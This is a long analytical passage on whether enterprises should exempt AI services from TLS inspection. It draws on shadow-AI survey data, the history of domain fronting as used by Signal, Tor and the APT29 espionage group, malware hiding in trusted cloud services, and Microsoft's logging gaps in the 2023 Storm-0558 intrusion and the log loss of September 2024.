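Personal accounts weaken Microsoft's argument from reputation. If an employee pastes a customer list into Copilot from a personal account, the traffic still meets every condition Microsoft gives for trusting it, because Microsoft manages and encrypts the traffic and authenticates the user.

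Work use of personal accounts is probably a common problem with AI services. *Fighting the Shadow AI Threat* (Coker, 2026), an article sponsored by the security vendor Akamai, cites Akamai research in which nearly half of all enterprise AI conversations took place in personal accounts. Akamai sells products to deal with this problem. The figure also covers AI services in general, so Copilot's share may be quite different.

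Microsoft argues that checks should happen inside its service. Microsoft 365 has its own threat detection and data loss prevention, and the company says a customer's proxy mostly duplicates these or interferes with them. This approach works well for employees using work accounts, because their employer can set its own rules and the checks apply both in the office and at home. It also avoids the security risks of intercepting traffic.

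But a company's settings for its work accounts don't normally govern an employee's personal account. In its August notice, Microsoft suggested a separate control, TenantRestrictions, to organizations that had blocked Copilot's address to keep people from signing in with personal accounts. The control can restrict those sign-ins on networks and devices that the company manages, while leaving Copilot available.

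A company that sets up both controls has a reasonable case for exempting Copilot. Its staff can't easily use personal accounts at work, and Microsoft's DLP checks what they do with their work accounts. The company still depends on Microsoft to run the checks and keep the records, but it has other controls in place of the proxy. The exemption is much harder to defend without the restriction on personal accounts, which Microsoft's general advice to trust the traffic doesn't mention.

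Microsoft is more worried about encryption when the traffic belongs to other AI services. *Uncover shadow AI, block threats, and protect data* (Jain, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, lists encrypted traffic among the causes of security teams' "growing blind spots". Microsoft now sells products to address these blind spots. In a July notice, Microsoft (2026) announced that Purview DLP would inspect AI prompts and responses at the network level, and told customers planning to use the feature to check that their TLS inspection was ready. Microsoft is also previewing a tool that logs prompts and agents' MCP traffic as they cross the network. The company says both often escape traditional logging because they travel inside encrypted connections.

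Microsoft's advice to exempt Microsoft 365 from inspection is compatible with its advice to inspect other AI services if Microsoft's service has good internal controls and the customer has no equivalent controls in the other services. Microsoft benefits from both positions, because customers who exempt Microsoft 365 rely on its built-in controls, and those who inspect other AI services can buy the inspection from Microsoft. The test for any provider should be whether its controls cover the accounts that employees actually use, and whether the customer has turned them on.

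### What surveys measure

At least some customers don't follow the vendors' advice. In a May post on Netskope's forum, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork*, agus.rachman-0f6ca53d (2026) reported that Cowork didn't work for users behind Netskope's gateway and that other customers seemed to have the same problem. The certificates in ChatGPT's Mac app also suggest that some very large companies wanted to inspect its traffic badly enough to arrange an exception with OpenAI.

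The best figures on inspection in general come from traffic rather than a questionnaire. *Five ways SASE helps with TLS inspection*, an SC Media commentary promoting a type of cloud-based network security, reports on 1.46 trillion network flows from 2,500 enterprises, analyzed by the writer's team. Nearly half of the companies used TLS inspection, but only 3% inspected every relevant encrypted session. Partial inspection therefore seems normal among companies that inspect at all. The figures cover all encrypted traffic, with no separate result for AI, and may be older than the surveys below.

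The writer adds that companies with inspection block 52% more malicious traffic than those without it. Some of that difference may have other causes, because a company that sets up inspection is probably more careful in other ways too.

Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026) comes closest to measuring AI exemptions. Cybersecurity Insiders, a research company, surveyed 1,042 security and IT professionals in early 2026 with support from Check Point, which sells inspection products. Only 24% reported that their network security tools could fully inspect AI traffic without slowing applications down. The other 76% had not necessarily exempted it, since some may inspect everything and accept the delay.

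In the same survey, just 13% of respondents claimed that their security controls could fully inspect traffic to services such as OpenAI and Anthropic and enforce policy on it in real time. Somewhere between 14% and 32% answered that this traffic bypasses inspection. But traffic can bypass inspection because an administrator exempted it, because the company doesn't decrypt anything, or because employees work from home without going through the company's gateway. The question didn't separate these cases.

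Check Point gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points, which covers only chance variation in the sample. The respondents came from Cybersecurity Insiders' own community of security professionals, who may not be typical.

Questions about "visibility" produce even less consistent results, with the reported share of organizations that have it ranging from 5% to 90%. The figures come from Check Point's survey and two other sources. Security Magazine's *Nearly Half of Organizations Lack "Full" Visibility Into Employee AI Usage* (2026) covers a report by Bitdefender, a security vendor. Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026) covers a survey by an association of security leaders and the vendor ArmorCode.

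| Source | Sponsor | Who responded | What they reported having | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point | Check Point | 1,042 security and IT professionals | Full visibility into all generative AI tools and services in use | 5% |
| Security Magazine | Bitdefender | Managers and practitioners | Full visibility into approved and unapproved AI use | 51.8% |
| Security Boulevard | Purple Book Community and ArmorCode | More than 650 senior security leaders | Visibility into their "AI footprint" | 90% |

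Wording probably explains much of the gap. Check Point's respondents could choose "good" or "partial" visibility, so someone with decent but incomplete records had no reason to claim full visibility. The 90% figure includes any degree of visibility. In the same survey, 59% confirmed or suspected that staff in their organizations were using AI tools without approval ("shadow AI"), so many who claimed visibility must also have doubted that they saw everything.

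Survey answers also vary with the respondent's job. In Bitdefender's results, 57.8% of managers believed they had full visibility, compared with 45.9% of practitioners. Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), a vendor's summary of research by the training organization SANS, shows a similar gap, with 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners reporting a formal program for AI risk. Practitioners are more likely to know what the logs contain, so a survey of senior leaders probably overstates how much monitoring takes place.

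Fewer organizations seem to have the tools to oversee AI use. BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage shadow AI* reports on a survey of 600 IT leaders by Cato Networks, which sells network security. Only 26% had a way to monitor AI use, and 49% either didn't track it or dealt with it only when an issue arose. Among Check Point's respondents, 15% enforced DLP configured specifically for AI. In the SANS survey, 16% monitored continuously. None of these figures shows how many organizations keep the prompt logs an investigator would want.

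SANS also found that 47% of organizations trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without auditing them, although 69% do some kind of risk assessment of third-party AI. The 47% figure is the closest measure of reputational trust in the surveys, but it concerns how customers vet suppliers, so a company could skip the audit and still decrypt every request to the vendor.

None of these surveys measures how many organizations exempt AI services from inspection, or why. Researchers could find out by asking practitioners whether they decrypt traffic to each of the main AI services and, if not, whether they chose to exempt the service, inspection broke the app, or they don't inspect any traffic. Vendors may already have some of the answers. Microsoft counts how much of its traffic customers intercept at each location to generate its alerts, and companies that run inspection gateways in the cloud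 could count the exemptions in their customers' settings.

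## Domain fronting: an earlier case of traffic protected by a trusted name

Domain fronting used shared cloud hosting to make a connection to one service look to an observer like a connection to another, such as google.com. Large hosting networks carry many customers' websites and apps on the same machines, and for some years several of them accepted connections in one customer's name and delivered them to another.

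Anyone monitoring the traffic from outside had to trust the familiar name or block everything that used it. Governments faced that choice when they tried to censor messaging apps, as did companies when spies adopted the same technique. The hosting companies ended most of the practice, mainly between 2018 and 2024, for reasons their critics dispute.

### The price of blocking Signal

Domain fronting had ordinary uses before political ones. *Fastly to block domain fronting in 2024* (Cimpanu, 2023) traces its popularity to mobile app developers in the early 2010s, who used it to expand their own servers without constantly releasing app updates. *Measuring CDNs susceptible to Domain Fronting* (Subramani, Perdisci and Skafidas, 2023) credits *Blocking-resistant communication through domain fronting* (Fifield et al., 2015) with introducing it to researchers. Fifield's team tested a small number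 of popular hosting networks, mostly by hand.

"Blocking-resistant" is a fair description, because a censor could always block the traffic if it accepted the consequences. A government can block one messaging app with little harm to itself. If it also blocks Google, it cuts off search, email and every local business that relies on Google's servers, and much of the harm falls on its own economy.

In December 2016, users reported that Signal, an encrypted messaging app, had become unreliable in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates. Signal found that several internet providers were blocking the app, and within days it released a version that used domain fronting for people with phone numbers from those two countries. Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, announced the change in *Doodles, stickers, and censorship circumvention for Signal Android* (moxie0, 2016). He wrote that these countries would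 have to block all of google.com to block Signal.

That announcement was public, but it didn't help the governments block Signal. Signal also used the technique in Oman and Qatar, and users in any country didn't have to set anything up. In *A letter from Amazon* (moxie0, 2018), Marlinspike reported that all four countries still blocked direct access after a year and a half, but that Signal had stayed usable there because none of them was willing to block Google.

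China, by contrast, blocked all Google services in June 2014, according to SecurityWeek. Until then, a circumvention tool called GoAgent had used Google as cover there. Losing Google presumably did less harm in China than it would have elsewhere because the country had large internet companies of its own.

The hosting company's own policies could also prevent domain fronting. By 2018, Iran had blocked Signal for more than three years, but Signal couldn't get around the block by fronting through Google. Requests from Iran got past the censors, but Google refused to process them on the service Signal relied on because of how it interpreted US sanctions law.

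Access Now (2018), a digital rights group, told members of the US Congress that more than a dozen publicly funded tools used domain fronting, including Tor, a network that hides who is connecting to what. US agencies had supported the technique for about six years. It is unclear how many people relied on it, because the letter mentions millions of people using the tools each month but also hundreds of millions reaching news organizations through them.

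### Russia's attempt to block Telegram

On April 16, 2018, Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began enforcing a court ban on the messaging app Telegram. The court had banned it because it wouldn't give the security services access to users' encrypted messages. Telegram used Google's and Amazon's networks to stay available, so Roskomnadzor blocked large parts of both, disrupting other services that shared them.

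Fortune's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia's Service Ban* (2018) reported that Russia had blocked more than 15 million internet addresses after two days. According to *Russia adds Google IPs to registry of banned sites* (2018), the blocks cut off millions of sites, including those of many Russian businesses, and Roskomnadzor then blocked more Google addresses. By May 7, Access Now counted nearly 20 million blocked addresses.

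Telegram largely kept working, and Access Now partly credited domain fronting. Partial credit is probably right, because Fortune attributed Telegram's survival to proxy servers, which an app can move from one address to another without fronting. Either way, Russia had accepted much of the collateral damage without getting what it wanted.

Roskomnadzor also asked the hosting companies for help. The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018) reported on April 26 that the regulator was in talks with Amazon and Google. It complained that its contact with Amazon hadn't yet produced results, "perhaps for political reasons".

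### The same cover for espionage

Domain fronting protected whoever used it, including attackers. Dunwoody (2017), in *APT29 Domain Fronting With TOR*, reported that the hacking group APT29 had used it for at least two years to keep secret access to victims' computers. The security company Mandiant links the group to the Russian state. The connections out of a victim's network looked like ordinary encrypted visits to Google. APT29 had little to invent because the Tor community had already published the software for people under censorship. Using this published software also made the intrusions harder to attribute.

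Unlike Egypt's censors, a company in this position can inspect traffic from the devices it manages. Dunwoody wrote that finding this activity on the network requires visibility into TLS connections and good detection rules. A company that had exempted Google from inspection would have given up that visibility. Even with inspection, a company might have noticed that something was wrong without being able to see what the intruders were doing, because Tor adds its own encryption.

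Dunwoody considered monitoring the devices themselves vital against groups this skilled. APT29 had to install software and change settings on each machine. It deleted its installation scripts but left other traces, which investigators could find regardless of how much anyone trusted Google.

Most attackers seem to have managed without domain fronting. Subramani and colleagues cite research by the security company BlackBerry on Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals also use. Only about 3.5% of the copies BlackBerry examined used domain fronting, though the technique may have mattered more to the attackers who most wanted to stay hidden.

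### Why the hosting companies stopped it

On April 13, 2018, Tor's developers noticed that domain fronting no longer worked on Google. Google told The Verge that it had never supported the practice, which had worked only because of a quirk in its software, and that a planned update had removed the quirk (quoted in CircleID's *Google ends domain fronting used by censorship tools*, 2018).

According to Marlinspike, policy groups pressed Google in early 2018 to change its reading of the sanctions rules so that Signal could work in Iran. He believed the campaign backfired by drawing the attention of Google's leadership, who began to ask whether to provide cover for sites that whole countries wanted to block. A month later, Google gave Signal 30 days' notice that fronting would stop working. The Tor Project, in *Domain Fronting Is Critical to the Open Web*, complained that it had received no notice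 from Google or Amazon.

Signal then prepared to move to Amazon's network and disguise its traffic with the name of Souq.com, a site Amazon owned. Signal's code is public, so someone spotted the change and posted it on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, where Amazon employees apparently saw it. Amazon wrote that Signal had no permission to use Souq.com's name and threatened to suspend its account immediately if it used other people's domains as a disguise. Marlinspike wrote in his post that he didn't think Signal was breaking the terms Amazon had cited.

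In the same week, Amazon announced that it would block domain fronting for all customers. AWS's *Enhanced Domain Protections for Amazon CloudFront Requests* gives two reasons. Malware could use the technique to get around restrictions, and no customer wants to find a stranger masquerading as its domain. From then on, Amazon would check that the name on a connection belonged to the customer receiving the request.

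Other companies followed over the next six years.

| Company | When it acted | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2018 | A planned software update ended something it had never supported |
| Amazon | Announced in April 2018 | Malware, and misuse of customers' names |
| Microsoft | Announced in March 2021, with enforcement in stages from November 2022 | Abuse by criminals and other attackers |
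| Fastly | Early 2024 | Abuse by malicious outsiders |

Microsoft was the most open about the trade-off. In *Securing our approach to domain fronting within Azure* (2021), it acknowledged that some uses supported free and open communication, but decided that the abuse outweighed them. Enforcement took years, partly because ordinary customers' systems also relied on mismatched names. Microsoft first applied the block only to services created from November 8, 2022 (*Generally available*, 2022), then relaxed the rule where both names belonged to the same customer subscription (*General availability*, 2023). After more feedback, it postponed the block on older services to January 22, 2024 (*Delaying Domain Front Block on Azure Front Door and CDN services*, 2023).

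### Did Russia force the change?

Access Now accused Google and Amazon of giving in to repressive governments for commercial reasons. Its letter noted that the Russian regulator had called on Google to stop Telegram from using domain fronting, then gladly publicized Google's decision. Five years later, Cimpanu recalled that "everyone suspected" Russian pressure.

Russia's mass blocking can't have caused Google's decision, because Tor's developers noticed the change three days before Russia began enforcing its ban on Telegram, and Signal had received its notice even earlier. Private pressure before then might have contributed to the decision.

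The timing fits Amazon better, since its announcement came about a day after The Moscow Times reported on the talks with Roskomnadzor. But Amazon also learned that week that Signal meant to use Souq.com, which would probably have been reason enough. The letter to Congress doesn't include evidence that the regulator's requests changed either company's mind.

Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Threatpost that Amazon was putting its business interests first. Amazon could have done so without any deal with Russia. Its paying customers had just lost access to Russian users because of an app that was using the same network to avoid being blocked, and any hosting company could see that this might happen again elsewhere.

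Some opponents of censorship criticized domain fronting. The developers of Psiphon, a circumvention tool, called it a half measure in *Why You Don't Need Google's Domain Fronting* (2018). They argued that it depended on Google's infrastructure without Google's agreement, so restrictions were bound to come as it grew more popular.

Access Now thought Google and Amazon had a duty to keep allowing domain fronting because of their size. In its *Message to Google and Amazon on domain fronting*, a staff member argued that fronting needs a company with enough market share and money to resist a repressive government, and that smaller groups can't fill that role. Even if Google never agreed to shelter anyone, people had come to depend on it, and Access Now wanted both companies to work with them on a remedy. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers call on Amazon and Google to reconsider ban on domain fronting* reported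 that US senators Ron Wyden and Marco Rubio also challenged the decisions in a letter to both companies.

Psiphon was right about how fragile the arrangement was, but this was little comfort to someone in Cairo whose messages had stopped arriving.

### What users lost, and what remains

Access Now's *Google ends domain fronting, a crucial way for tools to evade censors* warned of immediate harm to journalists and human rights defenders. Marlinspike concluded that the technique was now largely unworkable in the countries where Signal had used it, and wrote that the censors "didn't have to do anything but wait." Signal had only a few developers, and a replacement would take time.

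Tor moved to Microsoft's network, expecting to lose access to that too. It also came to rely on Fastly, which gave it much more warning than Google had. In October 2023, Fastly told the Tor Project that restrictions would begin on February 27, 2024, and sent a report of the traffic they would affect. Bocovich (2023) passed the message on to Tor's developers in *Fastly to block domain fronting in February 2024*. Fastly allowed existing uses to continue until their certificates expired or were replaced.

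Fifield (2024), in *Graphs of Snowflake bridge bandwidth since March 2024 domain fronting changes*, tracked two servers that carry traffic for Snowflake, one of Tor's circumvention tools. Traffic fell at both after fronting on Fastly ended on March 1, with a larger drop at one server. About two weeks later, that server regained a large amount of traffic within ten minutes. Fifield had seen a similar fall and recovery in October 2023, after Snowflake switched its default from Fastly to Cloudflare, but he didn't explain either recovery. The graphs measure only the amount of data, so they don't show how many users gave up during those two weeks.

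Domain fronting still worked on many networks after the largest companies banned it. In 2023, Subramani and colleagues tested 30 hosting networks and found that it worked on 22, including 16 where it worked for every domain they tried. The other eight networks, including Amazon's and Cloudflare's, blocked every attempt. Some companies had fixed only part of their systems, and network operators told the researchers that default protection sometimes covered only new customers.

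The number is probably lower now, because the tests came before Fastly's change and before Microsoft extended its block to older services. But Reversemode's *Signal's Censorship Circumvention is susceptible to AiTM attacks* (2026) found that Signal still turned on fronting automatically for phone numbers from eight countries on iPhones and nine on Android.

### How AI services compare

Domain fronting and AI services both involve traffic that is hard for an outside observer to read, and hard to block without disrupting legitimate use. They differ in who can address this problem.

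| | Domain fronting | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| The name an observer sees | A different service from the one the user reached | The service the user reached |
| Who can see the contents | The hosting company could see where each request was going, but not the text of Signal messages | The provider can read prompts and replies; an employer can too if it inspects the traffic |
| Who can stop misuse | The hosting company, by checking names | The provider, by acting on accounts; an employer, by inspecting traffic or restricting accounts |
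| Who pays if the observer blocks the name | Everyone in the country or company who uses the trusted service | Staff who use the AI service for legitimate work |
| Who pays if nobody checks | Victims of hidden intrusions, and owners of borrowed names | The employer, and the people whose data it holds |

The first row matters most for finding a remedy. Fronting left a mismatch between two names, which Amazon's software could detect without judging the content of the traffic. When an employee pastes customer records into an AI service, there is no such mismatch. The name on the connection is correct, and the account may be genuine. Detecting the misuse requires inspecting the content of the request and deciding whether it is allowed, which is much harder, particularly when misuse is rare and most alerts are false.

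When an agent uses hosted tools, its connections to other services don't cross the employer's network, so the AI provider's name is still accurate but less informative. Domain fronting had a similar effect on observers, but with hosted tools the provider documents the arrangement and does the work itself. Comparing names at the employer's gateway would show no mismatch, because the laptop really did connect to the provider.

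The provider is also better placed to notice misuse than Google was with Signal, because it can read the prompts it receives, whereas Google could not read Signal's end-to-end encrypted messages. However, a customer that has exempted the service depends on the provider to look for misuse and report it.

Employers have more choices than censors did. Egypt could see only a connection to Google and had to allow or block it. An employer can decrypt traffic on devices it manages, stop people from signing in with personal accounts, or keep records on the laptop. If it exempts an AI service from all three, it is in roughly Egypt's position, and its only reliable way to stop leaks is to block the service for everyone.

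Blocking an AI service becomes more disruptive as staff come to depend on it. A company trying out a chatbot could block it for a week with little trouble, but one whose programmers work through an AI agent all day would find this much harder, even after a serious incident. Domain fronting lasted so long because blocking it was so disruptive, so companies would do better to arrange some other check before they become this dependent on an AI service.

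The two cases also differ in who is harmed. When Google and Amazon ended domain fronting, the decision largely hurt people in other countries who had no say in it. An employer that exempts an AI service bears some of the risk itself, which gives it a reason to choose carefully. But if the exemption hides a leak of medical records, the patients are also harmed, and they probably never knew about the exemption.

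This history also supports an argument for privacy. Amazon's check treated Signal and malware alike, because both used a name that belonged to someone else. Likewise, an employer looking for stolen customer records and a government looking for dissidents could use much the same tools to read AI traffic, if the government could get its certificate onto people's devices. Inspection limited to a company's own devices and work accounts is easier to justify than a general weakening of encryption, which would expose the people fronting once protected.

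## Incidents in cloud services: what customers could see and what only the provider could

Companies that exempt a trusted service from inspection depend on its provider to notice misuse and keep records of it. Researchers have tested how quickly providers act on reports of misuse. In each of two incidents at Microsoft, in 2023 and 2024, some customers needed logs they didn't have and couldn't recreate.

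### How much malware uses trusted services

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Yao, Fuller and colleagues (2023) counted malicious programs that relied on legitimate web services. They randomly selected 3,000 samples from VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for scanning, taking 1,000 from each year from 2020 to 2022. Their software identified which services each program contacted and what the program did with the replies. They didn't count programs that contacted Google only to check for an internet connection.

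Of the 3,000 programs, 367 (12.2%) communicated only with legitimate services, and another 35 used both these services and the attackers' own servers. The number using only legitimate services rose from 53 in the 2020 sample to 141 in 2021 and 173 in 2022.

The researchers then added 7,000 samples that Netskope, their partner in the study, suspected of this kind of misuse. Across all 10,000, they confirmed 893 cases from 97 malware families, involving 29 services. Google Drive was the most common, with at least 263 samples from 24 families. The 12.2% figure better indicates how common the practice was, because it comes from samples the researchers chose at random.

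The security company Recorded Future found a higher share. At least 25% of more than 400 malware families had used legitimate services over two years, according to SC Media's *Web services increasingly leveraged in malware attacks*. Both figures could be right, because Recorded Future counted a family with one known sample the same as a family with thousands.

*Web of shadows* uses a much larger and somewhat newer collection of more than a billion observations that 36 security vendors shared from January 2020 to December 2023. The researchers extracted 7.7 million web addresses and 1.8 million domains related to malware. Those totals cover malware-related addresses in general, so they don't show what share belonged to trusted services. The data also ends before Microsoft discovered SesameOp, the malware that used an OpenAI service.

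### How providers responded to reports

Yao's team found 129 malicious files, posts and pages that were still online and reported them to the services hosting them. By the time they published, the providers had removed 65. These five services received most of the reports:

| Service | Items reported | Items removed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 42 | 11 | 138 days |
| GitHub | 27 | 1 | 103 days |
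| Discord | 21 | 17 | 2 days |
| Pastebin | 13 | 13 | 1 day |
| Dropbox | 10 | 10 | 11 days |

A provider's reputation was a poor predictor of how fast it acted. Google and GitHub, two of the best-known services on the list, together removed only 12 of 69 items, while the others removed 53 of 60 within two weeks.

Yao and colleagues partly blamed the reporting process, because Google gave them no way to submit their evidence and didn't keep them informed. That can't be the whole explanation, since Pastebin also responded without consulting the researchers and took only a day, while GitHub corresponded with them and took more than three months. The removal rate later improved. Georgia Tech (2023), where most of the team worked, put it at 79.8% that September.

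On average, 253 days passed between the creation of the malicious content and the first submission of the related malware to VirusTotal. Security teams may have found some of this malware earlier without submitting it, but the providers had the malicious content on their own machines throughout.

Outsiders can do more when a service publishes information about its accounts. The researchers started from one malicious Pastebin post, looked up other posts from the same account, followed a link to a second account, and found 76 more items for Pastebin to remove. If a service keeps this information private, only the provider could make those connections.

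### How the State Department noticed the 2023 intrusion

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China got into Microsoft's hosted email service, Exchange Online. The group read mail belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board brought together US officials and industry experts to study major incidents. It found that the intruders, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a stolen Microsoft key that let them open mailboxes as if they were the owners.

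The group connected to Microsoft's servers from outside, so its traffic did not need to cross the State Department's network. Inspecting traffic at the department's gateway would have revealed nothing, just as it would reveal nothing about an AI agent's hosted tools.

The department did have a Microsoft log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the applications opening mailboxes with the usual pattern. On June 16, a day after staff first spotted something odd, the rule produced several alerts.

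The activity behind the alerts might have been normal, the rule had raised false alarms before, and staff rated the event as only moderately serious. They investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft that day, a Friday. By Monday they had confirmed that an intruder was reading the department's mail.

The department could write the rule only because it paid for Microsoft's G5 license, which included the log. Few if any of the other victims had bought the same logging. The board also heard that few organizations analyzed this log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to because it contains so many entries. A company that had paid for the log but never looked at it would probably also have missed the intrusion.

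CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later imitated the group's access to see what traces that left. It concluded that the group could not have avoided creating entries in the log. At least for this intrusion, the log was very reliable wherever it existed.

### What the other victims lacked

Microsoft didn't know about the intrusion until the State Department called. It then identified the other victims, and the board found that only Microsoft could have identified most of them.

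Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that intruders had stolen the department's data, and initially dated the theft to June 21. Audit logs that Microsoft later provided showed that the intruders had had access since June 6. Commerce asked for the relevant logs so it could assess the damage itself. Microsoft turned on premium logging, but this captured only new activity. The board reported that Microsoft had never collected the earlier data, because Commerce didn't have the required license at the time.

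Microsoft also told Commerce that some of its information came from extra logs available to its internal teams. Commerce asked to see them but received parts of its own audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for, which weren't enough for a complete assessment.

However, according to CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025), Microsoft used MailItemsAccessed entries to identify everyone the group had targeted. If Microsoft had those entries for every victim, it isn't clear why it couldn't share Commerce's entries with the department. Microsoft may have kept a fuller internal record than it sold, or it may have relied on other data for customers without the license.

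Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had a similar problem. The UK victims lacked the premium logs, so the centre struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, though Microsoft may well have been right.

Some victims also doubted that Microsoft's messages were genuine. Don Bacon, a US congressman, received an email from Microsoft prompting him to change his password. He thought it looked fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed the password directly. The FBI told him about the intrusion a month later. Other victims dismissed Microsoft's warnings as spam.

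### What Microsoft changed

On July 19, 2023, about a week after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft announced that it would give more logs to customers without premium licenses (Foley, 2023, *Microsoft to broaden access to cloud security logs following China e-mail hack*). In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, Microsoft promised standard customers detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. It also doubled how long it kept standard logs by default, from 90 days to 180.

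The intrusion was only part of the reason for the change. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said in the announcement that her agency had been working with Microsoft on it for over a year. If they had finished sooner, Commerce might have had the records it needed.

Microsoft rolled out the new logs between September 2023 and June 2024, but customers didn't automatically get every log they were entitled to. CISA noted in January 2025 that customers had to turn on two of the logs themselves. Several cheaper business licenses included auditing but left it off by default, though CISA expected that to change. Administrators who had customized their mailbox auditing had to reset it or add the new logs by hand, according to a notice from Microsoft (2024).

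A small company could therefore have read the announcement, assumed it was covered, and discovered after an intrusion that its mailboxes had no access records. The 180-day limit could also be too short. If an intrusion went unnoticed for 253 days, like the average malicious item in Yao's study, the company would have lost the entries from the intrusion's first ten weeks unless it had saved copies.

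### The logs Microsoft lost in September 2024

Three months after completing that rollout, Microsoft began losing customers' logs. A bug in its internal monitoring software stopped some machines from uploading records. The software kept saving them locally, but if the storage filled up before someone restarted the system, new entries permanently overwrote old ones, according to an account of Microsoft's explanation on the security news site CISO2CISO.

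Business Insider's *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products* (2024) first reported the loss on October 4. In its notice to customers, Microsoft said the malfunction lasted from September 2 to September 19 and listed four security products: Entra, which manages sign-ins; Sentinel, which collects logs and raises alerts; Defender for Cloud; and Purview, which includes the audit logs Microsoft had just expanded.

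Some gaps lasted longer than the notice suggested. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) gives Microsoft's dates for individual services, including these:

| Service | What was incomplete | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Entra | Sign-in and activity logs | September 5 to October 3 |
| Sentinel | Security alerts | September 5 to October 3 |
| Azure Monitor | Diagnostic logs | September 5 to October 3 |
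| Azure Logic Apps | Logs of automated workflows | September 8 to 20 |
| Azure Trusted Signing | Software-signing logs | September 8 to 27 |
| Azure Virtual Desktop | Remote desktop logs | September 14 to 29 |

Microsoft lost only some of the logs, and the services kept running, so customers had little reason to suspect a problem. Microsoft also undercharged customers for Trusted Signing because it used the missing logs to calculate their bills.

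Microsoft detected the bug on September 5. It told customers through the Microsoft 365 Message Center, Azure Service Health, or both. The listing for the Message Center notice, Microsoft's *Multiple Services* (2024), is dated October 3, four weeks after Microsoft found the bug. Some customers may have heard earlier through Azure. Only a global administrator or someone with a special privacy role could open the Message Center notice, and in many companies the analyst who relied on the missing logs wouldn't have had either role.

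A Microsoft vice president told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had informed every affected customer. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, knew of two customers that had lost data and hadn't heard from Microsoft. Mitiga advised companies not to assume they were unaffected just because they hadn't been notified, and to look for unexplained drops in the logs they had received. Mitiga sells log storage, but the advice is sensible regardless of who stores the logs.

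Microsoft determined that no attack had caused the bug. Someone could still have broken into a customer's account during those weeks, and some of the sign-in records that might have revealed it no longer exist.

A smaller gap had occurred that summer. *Microsoft Incident* (2024), a copy of a Microsoft notice, describes a configuration change that hid the final error results of some sign-in attempts from June 19 to July 29. The software company Graphisoft posted the copy on September 9, six weeks after Microsoft fixed the problem.

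### Three ways a provider's records can fail

The customers in these incidents lacked records for three different reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made the record | Commerce's premium mailbox log before June 23, 2023 | Logging that is on by default and included in the basic price |
| The provider has the record but the customer can't get it | The internal Microsoft logs that Commerce asked for | A right to the records, agreed before an incident |
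| Someone made the record and then lost it | The overwritten logs of September 2024 | Monitoring for gaps, prompt warnings, and a second record made elsewhere |

When a log search returns nothing, customers often can't tell whether the provider never logged the event, reserves the log for a more expensive license, or has lost it, or whether there was no event at all.

Even the provider may not know how an incident happened. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key, including one involving a quantum computer. In September 2023, it said publicly that the key had probably been taken from a file saved after a system crash. It soon realized it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024. The board found that Microsoft lacked the logs to determine how or when the key was stolen. It is unclear whether Microsoft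 never recorded the relevant activity or recorded it and later deleted the entries.

Routine deletion can also remove records. The board heard that the intrusion may have begun before May 15, the date Microsoft had published, and that earlier activity might not appear in the logs because they were normally kept for only 30 days.

The board's recommendations partly cover all three failures. The board called on cloud providers to stop charging extra for security logs. It also wanted a minimum standard requiring any access to a customer's business data, including by the provider's own staff, to create a log that the customer could see for free for at least six months. For the most sensitive keys, it recommended keeping access logs for as long as the keys were in use and for at least two years after they expired.

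These rules would have helped Commerce, but they wouldn't have prevented the loss of logs in September 2024, when many customers were entitled to the logs and had them switched on. Exporting logs to a company's own storage protects against short retention periods, but it wouldn't have saved entries that Microsoft's machines never uploaded. A company would have needed a separate record, such as a log on its employees' laptops, which would have covered only activity on those laptops.

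A company can look for some of these problems before an incident. An employee could open a test mailbox, change a setting and download a file, then check whether each action appears in the provider's log. Repeating the test every week might also reveal new gaps. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes one from 2025, when Microsoft's Copilot Studio stopped logging some administrative actions. The test wouldn't reveal what the provider records but doesn't share.

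### The cases nobody reports

The 2023 intrusion came to light because the State Department had bought the right license, written a good detection rule and followed up on an alert that might have been false. If it had skipped any of those steps, the group could have gone on reading all the victims' mail, perhaps for months. Nobody reviews an intrusion that goes unnoticed, so published cases can't show how many similar ones there have been.

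Incident reports also tend to make logs look more effective than they are, because they mostly cover intrusions that left enough records for investigators to reconstruct in detail. One victim in 22 raised the alarm, but that is not a detection rate for cloud intrusions in general. Other victims might have noticed eventually, and less careful attackers might have alerted more of them.

Yao's figures are similarly limited because the random sample included only malware that someone had submitted to VirusTotal and that at least five antivirus products had flagged. The 253-day average leaves out malware that is still undetected, so the true average delay is probably longer.

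Microsoft's prominence in this history isn't good evidence that its records are worse than its competitors'. It has a very large number of customers, and a government board spent months examining one of its failures. The board did criticize Microsoft for lacking security controls that other large providers had. But a provider with poorer logs and less scrutiny might have a cleaner public record because fewer people would learn of its failures.

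Companies can get better evidence by hiring testers to misuse a service in agreed ways, without warning the security team. The testers know how many attempts they made, so the company can work out what share the team missed and whether the provider's logs contained those attempts.

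## Incidents in which AI services carried hidden traffic

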